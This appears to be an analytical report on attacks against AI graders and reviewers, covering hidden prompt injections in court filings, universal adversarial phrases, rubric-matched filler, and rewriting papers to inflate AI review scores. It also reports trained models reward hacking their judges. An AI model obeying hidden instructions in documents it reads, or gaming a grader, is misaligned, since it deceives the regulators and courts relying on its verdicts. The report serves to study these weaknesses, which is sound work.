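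A regulator with an official grader could more easily test whether hidden instructions changed a verdict. It would know that the model read the file, and it could run the same grader repeatedly with and without the hidden text and compare the verdicts. It could also make this test unnecessary by prohibiting hidden instructions whether or not they work, so that a provider whose prompt failed would face the same penalty as one whose prompt succeeded.

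## Hidden instructions in a Connecticut court filing

In August 2026 a Connecticut judge penalised a litigant for a hidden instruction that had not affected any ruling. The case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, appears to be the first in which a US court sanctioned someone for prompt injection. It resembles compliance grading more closely than peer review does, because courts, like regulators, make binding decisions on documents written by people with a stake in the result.

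### Schlegel's warning

Scott Schlegel, an appeals court judge in Louisiana, had already described the danger in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a November 2025 post about what might happen once judges and clerks used AI to summarise filings and check them against court rules. He had read about white text in academic papers and thought that litigants might copy the idea. Invisible instructions could "skew a compliance check", he wrote. In one of his examples, an automated review passes a defective filing because a hidden sentence told the court's software to confirm that the filing complied.

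Schlegel called this a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary. He said he was no expert in AI security and that vendors might already remove hidden text by default.

### White space on a printed page

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. He asked for a default, a ruling against a party that has not responded as the rules require. The court's chief clerk denied it. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default". He had added tiny white text under the heading and at the end, telling any AI model reading the document to agree with it and to work towards reversing the clerk's decision. Another filing from the same day contained a shorter version of the hidden text.

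Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text because he was working on paper. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), by the lawyer who first drew attention to the case, explains that Spader noticed odd stretches of white space in the two filings. In its first order, quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side*, the court contrasted the two filings with Elliott's other pleadings, which had no such gaps.

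The hidden words didn't show in print, but they left a gap on the page. Their discovery therefore depended on Elliott's clumsy layout and on a reader who knew what his filings usually looked like. Text underneath an image or beyond the edge of the page would have left no gap. If a regulator's grader reads each file first and passes most of them, a person may never look at the page.

On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself, warned him about concealed text and set a hearing for 4 August. Elliott emailed the defence's lawyers about the hearing that afternoon, but his next filing still contained a line of nonsense in white text. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with a hidden message in which he hoped nobody could see it and the other with a hidden link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video. None of the hidden text in these later filings was an instruction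 to an AI.

### The audit defence

Elliott told the court that he had been auditing its AI systems. He thought earlier rulings were wrong, and some orders had consisted of only the word "DENIED", so he wanted to know whether anyone was reviewing his pleadings. He said he had copied part of the instruction into the second filing by mistake and the later messages were a joke.

He later argued more carefully to 404 Media that if the court had an AI reviewer, the text would confirm this, and if it didn't, nobody would ever discover the text.

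It was reasonable for Elliott to want to know whether an AI was deciding his case, but his hidden instruction was a poor way to find out. If an AI had obeyed it and the court had granted his motion, he could not have told whether he had won on the merits. As Lin argued about hidden prompts in scientific papers, a real trap would ask for something harmless that its author could recognise. Elliott was also wrong that nobody would find the text if no AI was reading the filing.

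Spader did not believe Elliott. In his order, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, he points out that Elliott could have raised the possible use of AI in plain, visible words, and he treats the decision to hide the instruction as evidence of a malicious purpose. Concealment alone seems weak evidence, since any secret test requires it, but the request for a favourable result is much harder to explain that way.

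### A sanction for the attempt

Connecticut had adopted a court rule on generative AI weeks earlier, in June 2026. It requires people to verify what an AI tool produces before they file it, and is aimed mainly at invented case citations. Spader acknowledged that the rule did not cover Elliott's attempt to corrupt the input to someone else's tool, so he relied on the duty of candour, the good-faith certification that applies to every filing, and the court's inherent authority over its proceedings.

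He argued mainly that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opposing party, and that both must be able to trust that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer.

Under this reasoning, it did not matter whether the instruction had worked. Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings and that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He added that a concealed falsehood is still improper even if the person it was meant to deceive never reads it.

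Much of this reasoning would apply to a company that hid instructions in its technical documentation. The comparison with ex parte communication is weaker there, because a compliance review usually has no opposing party, but a regulator also needs to trust that the page shows everything in the file. The reasoning helps much less against rewriting that preserves the content. When the credit-scoring provider moves its forty-second limit to a table near the end, it sends no hidden message, because everyone can see every word.

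Courts give people without lawyers some latitude, but Spader held that that latitude covers a lack of legal training, not misuse of the process. He called it "stunning" that Elliott had continued after receiving notice of the hearing. Even so, he chose a mild sanction. Elliott can no longer file electronically and must bring paper copies to the clerk's office. His case continues, and he may still use AI to prepare filings if he verifies the results.

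The law firm Alston & Bird describes prompt injection as an inherently digital tactic that paper filing will prevent. Elliott disagreed and told 404 Media that light grey text on a paper filing could still end up in the court's scanned copy. The sanction does block the easiest method, since white text vanishes when printed, but faint text may survive, and courts often run scans through software that turns images of letters back into text.

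### No sign that an AI read it

The case proves that a party to an official proceeding secretly tried to influence an AI reader, but not that the method works on courts. Zeller's *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions* reports that Spader worked from a printed copy and denied the motion on its merits, so there is no sign that the text reached a court's AI or affected the outcome.

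Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, warn that this protection will last only until the Connecticut courts adopt AI for reading filings. It may already be weaker than it sounds, since Spader used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian court decision for this order and AI features in the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. Neither use involved a party's documents, but a judge who had a model translate a party's foreign-language exhibit would be exposed to any instructions hidden in it.

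404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT produced a decision against the motion and, when asked about prompt injection, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT resisted the injection, because the motion might well have lost anyway, 404 Media reports no comparison with a clean copy, and a model's own account of what influenced it is not very reliable. ChatGPT also seems to have mentioned the hidden text only when asked, so a clerk who didn't ask might never have learned about it.

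Other lawyers had run similar tests before the case. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that some models quickly noticed the hidden text and pointed it out while others did not, but it gives no rates. These mixed results are consistent with the peer-review experiments, where the effect depended heavily on the model and the wording.

In the Brazilian case that Spader had translated, the court did use AI. Lee and Wood recount that in May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas found that a filing by two lawyers contained a hidden instruction for the court's AI to treat the filing lightly and not challenge the attached documents. The court's system, Galileu, detected the passage and blocked it before it reached the model. The lawyers had to pay a tenth of the sum at stake, about US$16,000, and the court referred them to the bar for discipline.

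Both attempts failed, but both were also caught. An instruction that worked might never be discovered, so these two failures are weak evidence of how often the method fails.

*Bug of the Week* (Mound, 2026), an April post by the security firm Shinobi, reports that a retailer's automated product-compliance check gave a "test passed" verdict to a 30-word PDF without any laboratory results during a security test. Outsiders cannot check this account because Shinobi is describing its own work and does not name the client, but it is the closest of these incidents to a false pass from a compliance grader.

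### A litigant and a company under audit

Elliott had few resources and made little effort. His instruction is garbled and repetitive, and nothing suggests that he tried it on a model first. A company could test hidden text against commercial models and common extraction software, and check that the printed page looked normal. It could also pay people to reword the visible text of the whole document, which is much less risky. A competent company would probably prefer rewording, so crude cases like this one may be a poor guide to what regulators will face.

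He also had little to lose. The clerk had already turned down his request, and unlike the Brazilian lawyers, he had no law licence that a court could put at risk. He seems to have welcomed the attention, telling 404 Media that his "audit" had broadened the discussion of AI in the courts. A company that depends on customers and investors is unlikely to welcome such publicity.

A company also deals with the same authority repeatedly, for each product and major update, which gives it more chances to learn what a grader scores highly. But if the authority catches it once, officials have a reason to reopen its earlier files and may be more suspicious of everything it sends afterwards.

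Patent applicants may be more comparable to audited parties than litigants are, because they are often companies that have lawyers and deal repeatedly with the same office. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, note that the US patent office charges extra for applications that are not in Word's DOCX format, and that its examiners use an AI tool to search for similar inventions. They argue that the office could not practically copy Spader's sanction and make an applicant file on paper. But it can strike a document, end the proceeding or refer someone for discipline.

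The worst outcome for the applicant would be an unenforceable patent. According to Bush and Gray, this requires clear and convincing evidence that the applicant intended to deceive and that the patent would not have been granted without the deception. If a hidden instruction failed, the patent would therefore probably remain enforceable, though the office could still impose the lesser penalties. Spader's approach is simpler to apply, because he needed to prove only that Elliott had hidden the instruction on purpose.

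Deterrence depends as much on the chance of discovery as on the size of the penalty, and that chance could be lower or higher for a company than it was for Elliott. Court filings have many readers. Elliott's opponents received his motion, and 404 Media could download it from the court's website and find the hidden text. Some of those readers are also potential victims. In Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, a post promoting the publisher's own legal AI tool, Schlegel points out that hidden instructions could just as easily target an opposing lawyer's software.

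A provider's technical documentation has far fewer outside readers than a court filing because no opponent receives a copy, so a company's hidden text could go unnoticed for longer. But while Elliott could act alone, a company's filing usually passes through engineers, managers and lawyers, any of whom might find the text or report it. The regulator can't rely on them to do so and would have to search the files itself.

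## Adversarial strings and rubric-matched filler against model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two, and a compliance grader is one kind. In laboratory experiments, researchers have raised the scores that model judges give by adding visible words to the text, sometimes nonsense and sometimes a few bland sentences. A search for hidden text will not catch these additions. The texts in these experiments are mostly summaries, chatbot replies and answers to questions, all far shorter than a technical file.

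### One phrase for every text

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a *universal phrase*, a short string that raises the score of whatever text it follows. Let s(x) be the judge's score for text x, and let x + δ be the same text with the phrase δ at the end. They wanted the phrase with the highest average score over many texts:

δ* = argmax over δ of the average of s(x + δ)

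A program built the phrase one word at a time, keeping whichever word raised the average most. The phrase doesn't have to be an instruction or even make sense.

The search for adversarial words used FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, with 40 summaries and 24 chatbot replies. Four words were enough to raise most average scores close to the maximum of 5.

| Texts and criterion | Average score without the phrase | Average score with the phrase |
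|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| Chatbot replies, overall quality | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Chatbot replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 |

When the same model compared two texts instead of scoring one, the phrases raised a text's average probability of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparison is harder to attack because the phrase has to work against any rival text. Most compliance graders score a document on its own, which makes them more vulnerable to this attack.

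The phrases transferred unevenly to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They worked on nearly all the models when the models judged a reply's continuity, but less well when the stronger models judged overall quality. Shorter phrases affected GPT-3.5 more, perhaps because the longer ones were too specific to FlanT5-xl.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. FlanT5-xl was already a poor judge, since its scores for the overall quality of summaries had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings. Four added words would also look odd at the end of a chapter on human oversight, and any official who read the page could ask about them.

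Software can look for adversarial strings too. Raina and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, to separate clean from manipulated texts, with F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82. But perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so four odd words would barely change it in a file of several hundred pages. An operator would have to check such a file passage by passage.

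### Stronger judges and stronger attacks

Maloyan and Namiot tried four attacks on five judges, ranging from a plain command to strings that a program refined using the judge's responses. When the manipulation was in the text under evaluation, which is normally the relevant case for an audited party, the average success rate was between 35.7% and 53.2%, depending on the attack. The range rose to between 47.2% and 68.5% when the manipulation was in the operator's instructions.

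The refined strings succeeded in 73.8% of attempts on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, compared with 45.7% on GPT-4 and 42.9% on Claude 3 Opus. A two-point change in the score could count as a success, but it matters to a provider only if it crosses the pass mark. If only changed verdicts count, the rates for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were 26.3% and 24.1%. The transfer rates above 50% mentioned earlier were for attacks between open models. From open models to GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the rates were only 22.4% to 35.2%.

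*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) restates these success rates with wider margins of error. For the refined strings on Claude 3 Opus, the margin rises from ±3.7 to ±6.9 points, and the wider margin is about what 200 trials would give. The small gap between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 could therefore easily be due to chance.

Both models are long out of date. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer judges. The study added a fixed, readable piece of text to each of 300 harmful chatbot replies without changing the reply itself, and the judges had to say whether the reply was safe. The table gives the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe" after two of the additions: a sentence that appears to decline the request, and a preface that presents the material as coursework.

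| Judge | Apparent refusal | Coursework preface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, told to grade only content | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the judges' verdicts barely changed. DeepSeek's 3.5% is within its noise, because it gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of replies when it judged the same text three times. GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 4 have real but different weaknesses, so to exploit them an author would need to know which model the regulator uses, or test several.

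This experiment resembles a compliance document whose author opens a chapter with a reassuring claim and then describes an unchanged system. On the two weak judges, additions that made a new claim changed about three times as many verdicts as additions that only altered the tone. The AIReg-Bench prompt tells the grader to ignore a provider's self-assessment, which should help but may not be enough, since GPT-4o mini's ordinary prompt already told it to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe.

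A larger judge can be easier to fool than a smaller one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing a solution. On average across ten such responses and five sets of questions, Qwen2.5 72B accepted the response as correct 66.8% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the 7B version, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's rate ranged from 0.7% on one set of general questions to 28.2% on competition mathematics. A regulator that tested a grader on one article of the AI Act could not assume that the grader would do equally well on another.

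Zhao and colleagues discovered this attack by accident, when a model they were training stopped solving problems and produced only stock openings because the judge kept rewarding those openings. When judges reasoned step by step and voted over five attempts, the 72B model's error rate fell to 50.9%, but the 7B model's rose to 40.4%. A person would notice if a provider submitted a blank file, but might miss one section that had a heading and an introductory sentence but no substance. These experiments do not show whether a compliance grader would accept such a section.

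### Attacking the verdict or the explanation

Graders usually explain their scores, so an author might try to influence the explanation as well as the verdict. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, tested both approaches on judges that choose the better of two answers. In each case, a program looked for a string to add to the answer that they wanted to win. For the *verdict attack*, the program maximised

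P(target wins) − P(rival wins)

The *justification attack* maximised the target answer's chance of winning plus the probability of approving words such as "accurate" in the judge's explanation, minus the probability of disapproving words such as "irrelevant". The table shows how often the judge switched to the target answer.

| Added text | Qwen2.5 3B | Falcon3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
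| Successful strings with their tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Hand-written request to choose the answer | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Justification attack | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Verdict attack | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The rates for random and shuffled text show that the exact sequence matters and that extra words alone rarely change a verdict. The team counted only changed verdicts, so the justification attack's lower rate does not show that explanations are harder to manipulate. An attack could make the explanation more favorable without changing the verdict, as happened with one of the peer-review systems that Teo and colleagues tested.

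This test is weak evidence about the graders a regulator would probably choose. Both judges have only 3 billion parameters, and the program needed access to the model's internals to work out which tokens to change. A company can't get that access to GPT, Claude or Gemini, so it would have to build the string on an open model and hope it also worked on the regulator's model. Maloyan and colleagues did not test whether it would. A regulator that runs an open model on its own computers, perhaps to keep company documents confidential, would be more exposed, because the company could download the same model.

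Hand-written text is not capped at 5% either. Keuper's two plain sentences about a scientific paper shifted the judgments of much stronger models almost completely. Optimised strings are also harder to explain away than ordinary prose if a person finds them. A company could hide the string from human readers, but would then take on all the risks of hidden text.

### Why scoring models share weaknesses

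Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) argue in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that researchers should study retrievers, rerankers and reward models together. A retriever scores passages by their relevance to a search query, a reranker orders the best results, and a reward model scores a chatbot's replies during its training. Each gives a text a number meant to represent its relevance or quality. The models learn to do this from a limited set of examples, so a program that tries enough variations can usually find a bad text with a high score.

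The team edited irrelevant passages and rejected replies until they outscored good ones. The edits included simple changes such as misspellings and repeated words, swaps guided by the model's internals, and swaps for words that another language model predicted as plausible in context. Without special training, all three kinds of model failed in 93% to 100% of cases.

Those rates come from a program that could run for 512 rounds with 256 candidates in each, or about 131,000 scorings for a single text. A provider could run such a search only on a private grader. The plausible swaps took an average of 49 rounds to succeed against the reward model. A compliance chapter with dozens of swapped words might no longer describe the same system, in which case the author would be lying.

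The models' results differed more when the team inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a good text raised its score in 31.2% of cases for the retriever and 21.1% for the reranker, but only 2.3% for the reward model. Tamber and colleagues did not test model judges, and their models were small. Applying their results to judges is therefore partly an argument by analogy, though it is consistent with the findings on universal phrases, which came from a similar search.

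An operator may also use a retriever to select the parts of a long file that the grader reads. A provider could fill its favourable passages with the wording of Article 14, so that the retriever selects them and leaves out the passage about the forty-second limit. The closest test inserted the search query into irrelevant passages, which put a passage in first place only 4.3% of the time for the retriever and 3.1% for the reranker. A provider has an easier task, since its passages are already on topic and only need to be among those selected.

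### Filler that follows the rubric

An author can also leave a document's flaws in place and surround them with sentences that seem to meet each criterion. This *rubric-matched filler* reads like ordinary prose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, measured its effect using 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task, such as coding and open questions. One answer in each pair was known to be better.

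GPT-4o mini edited the worse answer in each pair. It could add a correct but trivial fact where the rubric rewarded accuracy, a general remark about the topic's complexity where it rewarded completeness, and a few linking words where it rewarded clarity. Its instructions were to make only a handful of edits, keep the errors and make no real improvements. Six judges then scored the answers, with and without the rubric. The table shows how often they identified the better answer, with some tolerance for near-ties.

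| Judge | Original, no rubric | Original, rubric | Filler, no rubric | Filler, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.5% | 70.8% | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.1% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 68.6% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 69.3% |
| o4-mini | 73.6% | 74.2% | 71.3% | 71.1% |

Filler reduced the judges' accuracy by 2.5 to 7.3 percentage points when they had the rubric, and by at most 3.9 points when they didn't. The rubric made five of the six judges more accurate on the original answers, but once filler was added, all six were slightly less accurate with the rubric than without it.

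The effect is modest, and part of it may reflect real improvement. GPT-4o mini may not have followed its instructions perfectly, and an extra correct fact or a shorter sentence can make an answer slightly better. But the edits were few, and nobody refined them against the judge. A provider could make more edits, refine them, and add filler to every chapter.

Li and colleagues also tested this kind of attack on creative writing, using a human-written rubric. Scores rose by at least half a point for 15% to 29% of the texts, compared with 4% to 19% of unaltered texts. They report a negligible effect on role-play dialogues, where the judge deducted points for specific faults instead of giving a general mark. That holds for the three ordinary models, but for the two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, the share of dialogues with a clearly higher score roughly doubled, from 15% to 30% and from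 13% to 25%. Stricter scoring rules may therefore help less with the reasoning models that operators now tend to use.

In the role-play tests, the judge also never found more than about 15 faults when it checked every criterion at once, even though dialogues contained up to 20 distinct ones. If compliance graders behave similarly, many small defects in a file could cause them to miss a serious one.

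### Training a model to please a rubric

A provider that practises on a private grader keeps whatever scores higher. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, automates this and repeats it thousands of times. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used it to train a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, one judge marked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later checked the marks.

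At regular intervals during training, the team calculated what share of the credit that answers had newly earned on the criteria was rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

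All three could plausibly occur in the credit-scoring provider's chapter on oversight, without the provider writing anything false. A grader might treat the override button as evidence that the officer can also interpret the score. It might read that a trained officer "reviews every refusal" and infer that the officer has enough time to do so. Or it might accept a paragraph on the importance of human judgement as evidence that people exercise it.

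Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a strong judge can't make up for a weak rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the same weakness in rubrics that language models write: if an essential criterion is missing, a response can violate it without losing points.

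None of these experiments used a legal rubric or a full technical file. Filler still seems more likely than nonsense strings to work on compliance graders, especially those that read one short excerpt at a time, because a few sentences make up more of the text. Human readers also offer less protection against filler. An official who found a meaningless string would have good reason to suspect manipulation, but general remarks about the importance of oversight would be very weak evidence of it because honest companies write them too.

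## Rewriting papers to please AI reviewers without changing the findings

An author can reword a document without adding filler. Scientific papers are well suited to measuring the effect, because researchers can change the prose while keeping the experiments fixed. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, the June 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, a team based mainly at the University of Oxford changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a typical conference paper's text, and often got a better review from the same model.

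### Raising the score without raising the merit

Let x be the original paper, f(x) the score an AI reviewer gives it, and V(x) the score that a consensus of careful experts would give it. The author looks for a new version x′ that solves this problem:

maximise f(x′), subject to |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε and perplexity(x′) ≤ λ

The first condition keeps the expert score about the same, with ε allowing for ordinary disagreement among experts. The second keeps the text fluent enough to pass as normal scientific prose. Better research would raise both f and V, but the attack raises only f.

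Nobody can compute V, so the team relied on changing only the abstract. This keeps the research equally good, but the paper's merit can change slightly because experts also value a clear abstract.

To find x′, a program asks a language model for four new versions of the abstract. It puts each one into the paper, has the AI reviewer rate the paper six times and averages the ratings. If the best version has a higher average than the current abstract, the next round starts from it. After five rounds the program has usually tried 20 versions and used about 120 reviews. For a ten-page paper this takes about five minutes and costs about $1.

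The team tried three rewriting strategies. In the *meaning-preserving* strategy, the model rephrases the abstract, then checks each version and discards any that change the meaning. In *rewriting*, it writes a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and can mention different facts but must stay faithful to the paper. In *overclaiming*, it exaggerates the paper's contribution in ways that may not match the content.

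Overclaiming changes a paper's content, because a claim that goes beyond the evidence is a new claim. But the model was prompted to do something milder than the definition, which was to cut unnecessary hedging and strengthen the framing without inventing results or exaggerating, so some of the output may have been harmless. The main finding doesn't depend on this strategy, because rewriting worked best with both reviewers.

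### What the success rate counts

The experiment used 100 papers: 40 human-written papers rejected by ICLR in 2025, 40 AI-generated papers rejected by a conference for such work, and 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The main results cover the 80 rejected papers. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, two of the smaller commercial models, reviewed them on a ten-point scale.

For the final test, the team compared eight reviews of the original with eight of the new version. An attack succeeded if the average rating rose and a one-sided rank test gave p < 0.05. With the best of the three strategies for each paper, about 38% of attacks succeeded. The rate was above 50% for papers that the AI had clearly rejected at first and below 30% for borderline ones. Successful attacks raised the rating by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT.

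Those gains leave out every paper on which the attack failed. If those papers' scores did not change, the average gain over all papers would be roughly 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT. Taking the best of three strategies also makes it more likely that a paper passes the test by chance. Even if rewriting had no effect, up to 15% of papers could pass, so luck may explain part of the 38% but not most of it. The team's finding that over 60% of papers scored at least slightly higher is much weaker evidence, because about half would do so by chance even with a single strategy.

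The evidence from journal papers is thin. The rewriting strategy succeeded on four of 20 papers with Gemini and one of 20 with GPT. The test would produce one success in 20 by chance.

Rewriting the abstracts raised scores for soundness and contribution more than scores for presentation, although a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. The rewritten abstracts were also slightly less fluent by the team's measure. Both results are evidence against the idea that the reviewers only rewarded better prose, but they don't rule it out, because fluency is a poor measure of clarity and the rewriting prompt asked for a clearer abstract.

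Repeated reviews of the same paper also tended to agree more after rewriting, so an operator who runs a grader several times and trusts consistent verdicts would be more confident in the inflated score.

### Six kinds of rhetoric

The Oxford experiment shows that wording can raise a score, but not which features of the wording matter. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied those features using 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human review scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the full papers along six dimensions, once in each direction, for example by presenting a paper's novelty more boldly or more cautiously. Further versions combined all six dimensions, bringing the total to 4,200 manuscripts. Five models reviewed them, and the experiment cost over $29,000.

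The team kept every version in its results, including those that scored lower than the original. The table shows the change in overall rating, averaged across both rewriters, all five reviewers and two review prompts.

| Dimension | What the "positive" version does | Positive version | Opposite version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Emphasises comparisons and patterns in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
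| Novelty stance | States supported claims more assertively | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope framing | Describes the findings as broadly as the evidence allows | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contribution structure | Lists and signposts the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | Uses more formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Linguistic complexity | Uses more sophisticated words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

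Evidence framing and novelty stance affect ratings most. Changing how a paper framed its evidence changed its chance of a rating of 6 or more (at least a weak accept) by 13 percentage points. Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference.

For novelty and scope, most of the gap comes from the cautious version losing points. If compliance graders react the same way, a provider that carefully describes its system's limits could score lower than one that reports the same facts more confidently. This would discourage the careful statements of limits that regulators need.

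The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results. They were instructed to preserve the findings, but the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations and equations, so some versions may have changed the meaning slightly.

Combining all six positive changes raised the average rating by 0.38 points when Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. A second rewrite by Opus raised ratings further, but a third added little. A provider that asks a model to make its document more persuasive may therefore gain almost nothing, depending on which model it uses.

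### Strict prompts

Li and colleagues also tried a strict review prompt, in which they required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Ratings of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points on average, from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower.

The strict prompt did not make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. The average gap between positive and opposite versions was 0.27 points under the standard prompt and 0.34 under the strict one. The team doesn't regard this as a real increase because the direction of the change varied between reviewers. A provider with bolder wording would therefore keep about the same advantage over a cautious one.

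### Why the gains differ so much

The Oxford gains look several times larger than those from the 4,200 manuscripts, in large part because the Oxford figures count only successes. Averaged over all papers, the Oxford gains are roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, close to the 0.38 that Opus achieved by rewriting each paper once.

The two studies also used their reviewers differently. The Oxford program consulted the target reviewer after every change and kept only versions that scored higher. Li and colleagues planned each rewrite in advance and kept the result. In one variant, they gave the rewriter a review of its first draft before it wrote the second, but these second drafts did slightly worse on average than those written without feedback. The review came from the rewriter's own model, which was usually not the model that gave the final score, and the team kept the second draft whether or not it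 was better.

A comparison in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* supports the view that selection matters. The paper's program could rewrite an abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and rephrase descriptions of methods, but it could not change data, figures, equations or numerical results. The table shows the average gain, on a ten-point scale, from this program and three simpler methods on the same papers.

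| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper after one review | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated search, abstract only | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Eight rounds on the whole paper with a fixed list of edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Up to eight rounds, with edits chosen from the reviews and only improvements kept | +1.53 | +1.02 |

Only 30.8% of the full program's rounds produced a version good enough to keep.

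The method in the first row comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which calls it "paper laundering". The researchers gave a model a paper and its AI review, asked for one rewrite and measured an average gain of 0.45 points. They point out that, unlike hidden instructions, this breaks no current conference policy. A single rewrite seems to gain between nothing and half a point, while a search that covers the whole paper can gain a point or more.

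The effect of a rewrite also depends on the reviewer. Across all the single-dimension rewrites in the study by Li and colleagues, both bold and cautious, Qwen 3.5 Flash raised its standard ratings by an average of 0.11 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its ratings by an average of 0.22. An author who tested a rewrite only on Qwen might submit a version that Sonnet rates lower than the original.

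### Low scores tend to rise anyway

Regression to the mean could also make rewriting look more effective than it is. An AI score depends partly on luck, both in the particular review and in whether the paper's wording happens to suit the model. A paper with a very low score has probably been unlucky, so its next version will tend to score higher however the author rewrites it.

Li and colleagues' results show this pattern. The combined rewrite raised papers that the AI reviewer had first scored between 1 and 3 by an average of 1.42 points, and lowered those it had scored between 8 and 10 by 0.88. When the team sorted the same papers by human score, the pattern largely disappeared, with average gains between 0.10 and 0.28 points in every band. The limits of the scale also contribute to the pattern, because a paper with the lowest possible score can't drop further.

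Papers that GPT-5.5 had first scored 3 or lower gained points even when Opus rewrote them to sound less novel. Under the standard prompt, these versions gained 0.42 points, compared with 0.50 for versions rewritten to sound more novel.

The Oxford team tested mainly rejected papers, and the ones the AI first scored lowest improved most. Regression to the mean probably explains some of that pattern, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because averaging eight reviews removes much of the random variation in scores.

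*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a rough way to separate regression to the mean from the effect of optimizing for the reviewer. Kaneko chose papers to which AI reviewers gave less than half the maximum score, so regression should have raised these scores too. On ICLR papers, ordinary paraphrasing of the abstract raised the average score from 4.2 to 4.6. A search guided by the reviewers' scores raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the model that wrote the paraphrases. Luck and ordinary paraphrasing together therefore seem to account for about 0.4 points, and the search for most of the remaining gain. Some of that remaining gain could also be luck, because the search picked the best of about 256 noisy averages.

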